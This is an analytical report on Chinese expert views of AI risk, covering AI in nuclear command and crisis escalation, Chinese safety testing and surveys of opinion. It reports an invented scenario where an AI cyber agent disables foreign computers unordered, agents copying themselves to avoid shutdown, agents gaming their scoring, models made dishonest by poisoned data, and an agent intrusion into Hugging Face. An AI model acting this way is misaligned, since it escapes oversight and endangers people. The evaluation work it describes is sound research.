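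Some Chinese experts doubt that AI could help a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reviews their writing, though it mixes civilian and military authors. The sceptics point out that drones with conventional warheads can't destroy reinforced missile silos and would struggle to reach launchers hidden in mountain caves. They also doubt that anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans for submarines. A scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing is more worried about China's submarines, because China has fewer than other nuclear powers and they perform worse. China has six submarines that carry ballistic missiles, while America has fourteen.

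Even if the sceptics are right about the technology, the danger could remain. Qi's dilemma arises when the weaker side *believes* its weapons are vulnerable, and it can't test the other side's secret sensors to find out. Horowitz (2026) makes the related argument that states confident in their ability to hit back are less likely to integrate AI in ways that cause escalation at machine speed. American efforts to track Chinese missiles could therefore encourage China to automate its own response, which would make both countries less safe.

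Qi wants the nuclear powers to promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first. China has made this promise since 1964, so the proposal would mainly require the United States to change its policy. It also raises the awkward question of whether China would keep its promise if it feared losing its missiles unless it fired first. Qi doesn't discuss this and writes only of a "relatively weaker side".

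### Winning the race and losing security

Qi thinks the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Each fears falling behind, so each treats the other's new systems as a reason to buy more of its own, and both end up facing faster and less predictable forces. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) applies the idea to AI and traces it to the American political scientist John Herz, who described it in 1950. Qi considers the AI race worse than a standard security dilemma because both countries hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour, rather than merely keep what they have.

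Arms control could slow such a race, but AI makes it difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Ding and Jiang explain, military AI is mostly software, which can sit in an ordinary data centre and change with an update. Private companies develop much of it, which adds parties to any agreement. In the exchange to which Xiao contributed, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, adds that nobody can easily tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI. To find out, inspectors would have to look so closely that they might learn how to defeat the weapon.

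The claim that an AI arms race is already under way has less support. Ding and Jiang present China's DF-41 and DF-17 missiles as part of its response to American military AI. But Chinese state television was already reporting on the DF-41's test flights in November 2017, seven months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, its best-known early AI programme. Missiles take many years to develop, so the DF-41 can hardly have started as a response to AI. It is better explained as a response to American missile defences and precision weapons, which had worried Chinese strategists since long before Project Maven.

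### When a malfunction looks like an attack

In her June essay, Xiao Qian warned that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September, Xiao (2026) names three kinds of failure that could set off a crisis: a false warning, a system that misidentifies what it detects, and an AI cyber operation that nobody ordered. Governments that distrust each other and have little time or information may mistake any of these for an attack and retaliate.

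The following crisis is invented, but each step uses a mechanism that she or her colleagues describe.

1. During a stand-off near Taiwan, an American AI agent is defending a military network. It traces an intruder into a Chinese network and disables several computers there. Nobody ordered this and nobody in Washington has noticed, so a communication channel can't help yet.
2. The computers carried data from China's early-warning radars. Chinese operators see part of their coverage disappear, and their own AI system classifies the failure as an attack. A channel helps here if Beijing is willing to ask what happened. It may hesitate, because the question reveals that China is partly blind.
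3. Chinese leaders suspect that the Americans are blinding them before a strike. They have perhaps an hour before they must decide whether to move their mobile missiles out of their bases. A channel helps most at this point. The Americans can find the agent, shut it down and say when the fault began and which systems it touched.
4. The Americans say it was an accident, which is also what an attacker would say. The call works only if the Chinese can check something for themselves, for instance that the intrusion stopped at the time the Americans gave.
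5. If they aren't convinced, the missiles leave their bases. American satellites notice, and software flags the movement as preparation for a launch. A second call can explain that the move is defensive, but each side now has real military activity to worry about as well as a computer fault.
6. One government decides that the danger is useful and raises the pressure to win concessions over Taiwan. A channel doesn't help much any more, because the problem is no longer a misunderstanding.

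Qi's proposal for a hotline suits the third and fourth steps. He wants it only to establish whether an AI fault is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and to leave arguments about blame for later. The two sides would agree in advance on a short form covering the incident's time and sector, how confident they are about who caused it, any signs of fakery and what they have done to contain it. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre adds that such channels need a technical way to tell a genuine failure from a deliberate act. Neither explains how a government could prove its account without revealing secrets about its networks.

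Xiao would start smaller, with a named emergency contact in each relevant agency. She points out that a hotline between leaders wouldn't connect the government officials who have authority to manage a crisis with the people who understand a frontier model, who mostly work at companies and universities. In the third step, an official who answers the phone but can't reach the agent's engineers has nothing useful to tell Beijing.

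The main evidence that hotlines work comes from the Cold War. Dong Ting, also at the Tsinghua centre, recalls that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong thinks the link gave leaders a few hours in which to avoid irreversible decisions. She proposes a similar pause before governments respond to a suspicious video or other AI-generated content. A pause would work much better for a fake video, which does its damage by angering the public, than for a missile warning, when leaders have less than a few hours to respond.

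The Soviet example also assumes that both sides answer calls. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that China cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and didn't answer the US defence secretary's calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. In November 2023, some fifteen months after the channels were cut, the two governments agreed to restore high-level military communications, according to USIP, an American peace institute. Xiao says that official channels must stay open "even in times of crisis", but addresses this to both governments and doesn't mention that Beijing closed them. A channel for AI incidents would need protection against such breaks, perhaps through a rule that neither side may suspend it in protest. The two governments agreed to create a channel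 for AI incidents in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes it as voluntary and without any means of verification.

### Beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons

When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. It was the first time China had made such a statement, and according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate.

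The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems also detect attacks, plan responses and carry orders. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants both countries to weigh AI's benefits too. Other Chinese experts hope AI will help early-warning staff tell false alarms from real ones. Qi argues that keeping AI away from the launch button isn't enough to address the risks, because AI is embedded at many points in large systems of people and machines.

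Sun's alternative is to divide nuclear systems and crisis scenarios into steps, find the risks in each and agree on red lines. He doesn't carry out the exercise, but it might look like this:

| Task | What AI might do | What could go wrong | Does the 2024 sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sort radar and satellite data | A false alarm, or a missed attack | No |
| Finding targets | Track the other side's launchers | The other side fears losing its weapons | No |
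| Advising leaders | Summarise events and suggest responses | Leaders follow bad advice they had no time to check | No, if a person still decides |
| The decision to use | Choose whether to fire | People lose control of nuclear war | Yes |
| Sending orders | Route and protect messages | A forged or blocked order | Not clearly |

The third row is the hardest to regulate. Sun addresses it in Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the exchange that also included Kahl and Xiao. He distinguishes systems that need a person's approval before acting, systems that act while a person watches and can intervene, and systems that act alone. He would allow the last kind for some surveillance and logistics, but never for nuclear command or choosing whom to kill. He also warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person's role is symbolic. Giving a president 90 seconds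 to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy the 2024 sentence. A stronger agreement might set a minimum time for human review, or require evidence that hasn't passed through the same AI system.

Sun also wants to widen the agreement. He suggests that China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, take it to the United Nations, and extend it to other weapons with a powerful deterrent effect. He leaves the definition of those weapons to unofficial talks. It will be hard to write because, as his own work shows, many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and he thinks separating the two is often technically impossible. A rule for "strategic" systems would either leave some of these out or cover a large part of both countries' conventional forces.

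A multilateral agreement also looks difficult. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country would sign a broader statement on responsible military AI. Trump and Xi have made faster progress. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but as he describes it, it has the same weakness, because being involved could mean only pressing a button.

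Kahl suggests adding a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. This would address the hypothetical crisis above more directly than another sentence on human control, because that crisis starts with an American AI agent in a Chinese warning network, not with a machine's decision to launch. The agent did not deliberately disobey orders, so the promise would help only if both countries also built technical limits into their cyber agents.

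### How much is evidence, and whose forces do they mean?

Nobody in this debate can cite a military crisis that AI has caused. The scholars have good evidence that armed forces are adopting AI, that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, and that people trust them too readily. Xiao can now cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case of AI carrying out a cyber operation that nobody intended. But the argument that an AI failure could be misread and lead to war rests on nuclear theory and Cold War history. Sun accepts that the probability of such a crisis can't be calculated, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI.

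*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the risks of AI might instead make leaders more cautious about where they use it, and calls the evidence on how armed forces will add AI to their nuclear systems "nascent" at best. Such caution is plausible in peacetime but less likely to last if one side thinks the other has gained an advantage.

The Chinese scholars differ in how far they apply their arguments to China. Qi is the most even-handed. He says that both armed forces are racing, that neither will make concessions on its own initiative, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentisation" of the PLA. But he names no Chinese weapon or command system. When he compares how the two countries restrain themselves, his main American example is a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development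 or fielding. He calls his Chinese examples "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but they are position papers and appeals to all countries, none of which a PLA officer would have to follow.

Xiao's September essay criticises both governments, and faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the official AI talks. The criticism is franker than in her June essay, but it concerns diplomacy, not the armed forces. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles. By contrast with Xiao, most of the writers belong to the PLA or the defence industry, and they describe many of the same dangers to Chinese readers.

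Ding and Jiang write almost entirely about the United States. They argue that American AI in early warning and command makes a nuclear war more likely, then recommend that China use AI to improve its own early-warning and command systems. They expect this to give Chinese leaders more time, reduce errors and make crises more stable. There is some logic to treating the two countries differently, because helping the weaker side's weapons survive an attack can make a crisis more stable, while helping the stronger side find and destroy them makes it less so. But this justifies hiding missiles better, not adding AI to early warning. Ding and Jiang also say that AI misjudges nuclear crises because it has too little data and can be deceived in too many ways, which applies just as much to a Chinese system.

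Ding and Jiang also describe launch on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's missiles land, as a high-risk policy because a technical fault or false alarm could trigger it. China Brief reports that the US Defense Department believes China is building sensors that would give it this option. If so, a false alarm from a Chinese AI system could lead to the accidental war that Ding and Jiang fear from an American one. Their article doesn't consider this possibility.

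## What have Chinese researchers found when they tested AI models?

Researchers who worry about misuse or loss of control can set a model a dangerous task in a closed environment and watch what it does, whereas scholars who write about escalation have no AI-caused crisis to study. Some of the people behind the best-known Chinese warnings run such tests themselves. Zhou Bowen co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's latest test report, and Zeng Yi is the last-named author on *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from his Beijing institute and its partners. Their choice of tests is also evidence of what worries them, since few people would spend months measuring whether a model can copy itself unless they thought it mattered.

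### Green, yellow and red zones

The risk framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 sets two warning levels. A model that crosses the yellow line, an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable risk, and developers should stop developing or releasing a model that crosses it. A model below both lines is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring.

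Testers place a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, what might cause the harm and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The same ability can therefore be more dangerous in one situation than another. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less worrying on a security company's isolated computer than in an agent that anyone can connect to the internet.

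The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also from July 2025, applied these levels to recent models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

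The tests cover less than the framework does. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider effects on society. The seven test areas are hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, scheming, AI research, self-replication and fraud by groups of agents. None of them measures accidents in critical infrastructure, so a model could be in the green zone on every test and still be unsafe to put in charge of a power station. The lab and Concordia also set the thresholds between zones themselves, and different thresholds would put some models in a different zone.

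### Hacking tests

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the latest edition, appeared in February 2026 and updated five of the seven areas. To test hacking, the lab used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets with real, publicly known software flaws. In many older tests, the model can assume its target has a flaw. PACEbench includes networks where some computers are secure, so an agent can waste time on the wrong one.

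Each agent had up to five attempts at each target and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In the table, a score of 1 means complete success. The overall score gives more weight to mixed networks and to chained attacks, in which the agent must break into one computer to reach the next.

| Model | Single flaws | Mixed networks | Chained attacks | Defended sites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
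| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
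| Grok-4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Claude, the best performer, exploited 10 of the 17 single flaws. Alibaba's Qwen3-max scored highest among the Chinese models, at a little over half of Claude's overall score. No agent finished the longest chained attack. Claude and Gemini broke into the first computer but strayed from the larger goal or failed to use the information they had found.

The lab's reported results are inconsistent for the defended sites, where a commercial-grade filter protects the flawed software. According to the text, no model got past a filter, but the table shows Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax each succeeding on one of the three sites. The overall scores include those successes. Without them, Claude's score would drop to about 0.27 and MiniMax's to about 0.09.

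The text is probably out of date, not the table. An earlier PACEbench paper, which Concordia AI summarised in 2025, tested seven models and found that none could get past such defences. The new report's conclusion also mentions seven models, though its table has ten, and its text describes Seed-OSS as the weakest model, though two others scored lower. If the table is right, some models can now get past these defences, which none could do months earlier, and the report's text does not reflect this.

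These scores are also a minimum, because the lab stopped each agent after 80 or 150 steps and gave them all the same tools. A determined attacker could allow more time and build better tools. The lab concluded that planning a long attack was beyond AI's "current grasp", but five months later OpenAI's agents kept up their intrusion into Hugging Face for days.

The lab also tested defence. It set an attacking agent against a repairing agent, which had to fix each flaw without breaking the website. After five rounds, the repairs succeeded in 90 per cent of cases and none broke the website. When the agents cooperated instead, up to 60 per cent of the repairs broke it.

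### Persuasion and deception

In another experiment, ten models tried to change the mind of an AI "voter". Between 82 and 99 per cent of attempts moved the voter's opinion at least slightly in the intended direction. When the models tried to manipulate its vote, their success rates ranged from 65 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 94 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao.

These figures reflect the voter at least as much as the persuaders. Developers train models to be agreeable, and the lab attributes the results partly to a "compliance-obedience bias". People may be harder to persuade. In the lab's earlier experiments with human participants, more capable models were generally more persuasive, but weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views. The lab also trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, using records of how people with different personalities do so. The models' opinions then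 shifted about 60 and 49 per cent less.

The finding on deception matters more for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. The lab found that flawed data making up just 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data was enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A company that adapts an open model to its own business could therefore cause this by accident. Reducing the share of flawed data helped only slightly.

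The lab also studied agents that save memories and build tools as they work. Some learned to exploit how their work was scored, and some reused unsafe tools. Reminding them to be careful gave only superficial protection, which agrees with what DeepSeek's engineers found when they restricted their own agents.

### Can a model copy itself?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents running on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had made working copies of themselves without human help. The Llama agent succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the Qwen agent in 90 per cent. Some agents could also copy themselves to avoid shutdown, or create a chain in which each copy made another.

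In March 2025 the Fudan researchers extended the work to 32 AI systems and reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 could replicate themselves. More capable models were generally better at it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested o3-mini and Gemini on similar tasks and judged the risk minimal. The Fudan researchers say they followed the same protocol.

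Their experiments show less than the 2024 title suggests. Copying an open-weight model means copying files and starting a program, which is routine work for a system administrator. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights. Any escaped model would then need powerful computers to run on and would have to keep running there unnoticed. Also, a model that copies itself because it was instructed to is not escaping human control.

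Shanghai AI Lab reached a milder verdict than Fudan in July 2025, putting most models in the green zone for self-replication. The two groups may not disagree much about the facts. Fudan treats a model's ability to copy itself as the red line, while Shanghai AI Lab also considers where the model runs and what might lead it to copy itself. Governments that agreed to ban self-replication would have to choose between these definitions, because under Fudan's, China and the United States had both crossed the line by 2024.

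*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a later study from Shanghai AI Lab, tested whether models copy themselves without being asked. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* describes two scenarios, one in which a system comes under heavy load and another in which the agent's own computing resources shrink. The researchers recorded whether the agent recognised a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a copy and checked that the copy had done its job. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

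This is better evidence about loss of control than Fudan's, because it separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its weakness is that copying can be sensible in such a scenario. Engineers design ordinary software to start extra copies of itself when a website is busy. Copying is worrying when an agent makes more copies than the job needs or makes them without permission. In February 2026 the lab added a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination, where the motive to copy is closer to the one people fear.

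### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, tracks models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers over time. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The safety score comes from tests such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines these into a risk index, which is highest for models with high capability and low safety scores.

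In a simplified version, such an index would be the capability score multiplied by the share of safety tests a model fails. A model with a capability score of 50 that fails 20 per cent of the tests would have an index of 10. If its successor scored 75 and failed the same share, the risk index would rise by half, to 15, even though the safeguards were no worse.

In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia reported that in the first year the highest index so far had risen by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry, while those for Tencent's Hunyuan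 rose steeply in biology.

In the biology tests, models showed rising ability but weak safeguards. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In one test of harmful biological questions, only 15 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35 per cent refused fewer than one-fifth. In a different test, 40 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths. The results depend heavily on which questions the testers ask, so whether the index rises or falls is more informative than its exact level.

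Models that design proteins raise biological risks, as general-purpose models do. Researchers from Peking University, two other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested them using 429 known toxins and virus proteins. In up to 70 per cent of attempts, they got a model to reproduce a harmful protein's sequence or structure despite its safety filters. The tests were done on a computer, and someone would still have to make the protein in a laboratory.

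Loss of control is the hardest risk for Concordia to measure. It can't wait for a model to escape, so it looks for early signs, above all dishonesty, because people can't correct a system that misreports what it is doing. In the first report, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of whether they lie, and 30 per cent of models scored below 50. But a model could lie to please its user without planning to resist control, or pass the honesty test because it had learned to recognise tests.

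In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can collect harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, but it is much harder to write down, or check, everything that an honest and controllable agent should do. Chinese regulators also already require companies to test refusals. If the trend continues, models could pass more of regulators' tests without becoming easier to control.

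Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models may have become far more dangerous in a few months, which the Hugging Face intrusion makes easier to believe. Version 2.0 may also measure risk differently, for example by adding harder tests on which older models score close to zero. Comparing the same models' scores under both versions would show how much of the rise is real.

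Concordia also has commercial and research ties to Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek paid it to test V4 Pro, and in November 2026 it published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai, which employs three of the eight contributors. These ties give Concordia access to models and engineers that a complete outsider would lack. They also give it a reason not to embarrass its partners, though so far it has published unflattering results about Chinese models.

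### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT is closer to the state than Concordia and tests fewer frontier risks, but its results on cyber misuse are among the most specific. It tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, by ChinAI's count. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the lowest-risk category.

Concordia reports that when people without expertise asked the models for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. CAICT judged that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers asked for malicious changes to existing code, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time. They refused less than 40 per cent of the time when faced with more sophisticated attempts to get round their safeguards.

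As usual, CAICT doesn't name the two high-risk models. It is also unclear how much harm the code could do to a well-defended target, or how much of it a beginner could have found with a search engine. A comparison group with internet access but no AI would answer the second question. Still, the results are hard to dismiss as foreign propaganda or a campaigner's exaggeration, because they come from the industry ministry's own think tank and concern companies the ministry wants to succeed.

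Many of CAICT's other tests concern accuracy or content control. In one, all fifteen models made things up more than 10 per cent of the time, according to ChinAI. In a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, CAICT found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". CAICT itself says foreign tests concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

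CAICT's February 2026 update, AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, nominally narrows that gap. Besides deception and loss of control, it added self-awareness, misuse in dangerous fields, agents, and uses in industries such as energy and finance. The year's first results covered agents that run on personal devices. According to Concordia AI, these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This matters because an agent that carries out a harmful instruction can do more damage than one that writes something offensive.

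CAICT announced tests for the first half of 2026 that covered only part of the benchmark, and it gave no date for testing all the frontier risks. Companies that expect a poor result may also choose not to register, so good results from those that register wouldn't show that Chinese models in general are safe.

### How outsiders grade Chinese developers

Foreign assessments often grade the company instead of the model. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers nine developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the developers on 37 indicators, based mostly on the companies' public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the survey.

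On existential safety, which includes plans to prevent loss of control, no company got more than a C-minus, and most got a D or lower. These grades give little support to the idea that only Chinese companies are reckless. The institute also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause if their models approach dangerous thresholds. It has long campaigned for drastic action against catastrophic risk, so its low grades may partly reflect strict standards.

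This method and Concordia's can lead to different conclusions about the same developer. The institute gives a poor grade to a company that publishes nothing, even if its model refuses every harmful request, and a company with excellent policies can still release a model that is easy to misuse. Concordia's kind of evidence is more useful to a government worried about what a terrorist could do with a downloaded model. A company's policies and record matter more when a government wants to know whether the company would stop a dangerous project.

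Direct tests by foreign governments are more similar to Chinese tests. American and British testers found the same weak protection against cyber misuse in Kimi K3 that CAICT had found in coding models, although the two sides used different methods and have opposite political interests.

### What the growth in safety papers shows

Concordia's counts of technical papers suggest that this kind of research is growing fast. In the six months before its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety. Concordia counted 57 papers for April 2026, almost four times as many. Its list of key research groups also grew, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026.

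The first figure is a six-month average and the later one covers a single month, which can be unusually busy or quiet, but a rise this large is unlikely to be chance. It shows that more Chinese researchers have the skills, time and permission to work on these problems. Safety may not be taking a larger share of their attention, though, because Chinese AI research overall has also grown. Measuring that share would require dividing the number of safety papers by the number of all Chinese papers on frontier AI, or comparing what laboratories spend on safety with what they spend on making models more capable.

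The count also combines very different kinds of work. The 2024 report included research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. A student with a few processors and an open-weight model can write a paper on getting models to refuse harmful requests, while a realistic test of loss of control takes a large team. Researchers who work on refusals may do so because they fear a catastrophe, or because they want a publication, a job at an AI company or a product that satisfies the internet regulator.

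## How widespread is the concern, and what do the sceptics answer?

Yao, Zeng and the other scientists who publicly warn of catastrophe are among China's most famous, but their views may not be typical. Their warnings disprove a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, who according to the Chinese technology site IT Home said in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom. It is harder to tell how many of the scientists' colleagues agree with them. The available surveys suggest that most Chinese people are optimistic about AI and also want rules for it, but they provide much less evidence about AI researchers' views.

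### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum. The table gives the main results in per cent.

| Statement or question | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI | 35 | 43 | 21 |
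| "AI will do more good than harm for society" | 80 | 7 | 12 |
| "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" | 85 | 6 | 9 |
| "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 26 | 61 | 14 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 33 | 18 |
| Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 64 | 19 |

The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two results are compatible if some students think extinction would be the worst thing AI could do but don't expect it to happen.

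American adults also put AI last in a similar poll, so that ranking isn't unique to China. The two countries differed more over a pause, which 51 to 61 per cent of Americans supported in 2023 polls. Age and education could explain part of the gap, because the American polls covered adults in general.

The sample is a reasonable guide to what China's future officials, engineers and executives thought in 2024, but not to what the Chinese public thought. Students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing with the government about regulation. They answered more than two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so the survey can't show whether students are more worried now.

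### Polls of the public

In 2023, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI (CLAI) surveyed a Chinese sample about pausing AI development. According to Corvino and Li, 27 per cent wanted to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6 per cent supported a six-month halt to all research on large models. A mandatory framework on ethics, safety and governance for models used in social services had 91 per cent support. Respondents evidently found rules much easier to support than a halt, although a "framework" could mean almost anything.

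A newer survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), covered attitudes to military AI in nine countries and had about 900 Chinese respondents. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.4 to the statement that AI would greatly expand China's economy, and 5.5 to the statement that machines must never decide whether people live or die without human control. Yet when they rated how appropriate it would be to use AI in a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved, the average was 5.0. A survey with only one of the last two questions could have suggested that the Chinese public rejects autonomous weapons, or that it accepts them. Neither question measures fear of AI escaping control.

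*Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 69 per cent of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This is the most recent figure but also the least useful, because the article doesn't identify the pollster, the sample or the question. The polling company Ipsos found 78 per cent in 2022, but without those details nobody can tell whether optimism has fallen.

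### What AI researchers think

The evidence on researchers is older. CLAI surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields and published the results by May 2023. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought people could achieve "strong AI", which covered both human-level AI and superintelligence, but most didn't expect it before 2050.

Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (November 2025) describes another CLAI survey, from March 2023, as the latest available. The survey found that most experts had a negative attitude to the development of large language models, and Fu concludes that scepticism is the prevailing consensus. That conclusion is too strong. As Fu notes, the survey came out before China's first AI chatbot, and some experts may have changed their minds. "Negative attitude" is also ambiguous, since experts may dislike language models either because they don't work or because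 they work too well.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China described the response to raising the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social network: "people don't think it's possible... they think it's years ahead". Only the first of these opinions, that it is impossible, is a reason to ignore the problem. The study calls its international comparisons speculative because few of its interviews bear on them.

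Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, looks at institutions instead. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition. She argues that the main Chinese debate sets control against speed, whereas the American one sets safety against speed. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator favour control, and worry that AI will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order. The planning commission and the industry ministry want companies and households to adopt AI quickly. She also finds a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, including Shanghai AI Lab and some academics, but thinks it has much less authority than either side.

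Lee is probably right about authority, but that doesn't show how many scientists are worried, because most researchers could share a view that has little influence on a security ministry. A better test would be an anonymous survey of a random sample of authors from recent Chinese AI papers, asking how likely they think a catastrophe is and by when.

### Language models are overhyped

Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people promise too much on the basis of isolated successes and ignore the conditions that made them possible. The AGI researcher Zhu Songchun called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He thinks enthusiasm for large models has pushed basic research aside. Fu also quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, who said large models had a "significant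 gap" to close before they could serve as tools of production.

The sceptics' best argument is that developers choose which demonstrations to publish, and a model that does well in one may fail in a factory where the lighting, paperwork or customers are different. Zhu runs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, which gives him a reason to want attention for other approaches, but he may still be right about language models.

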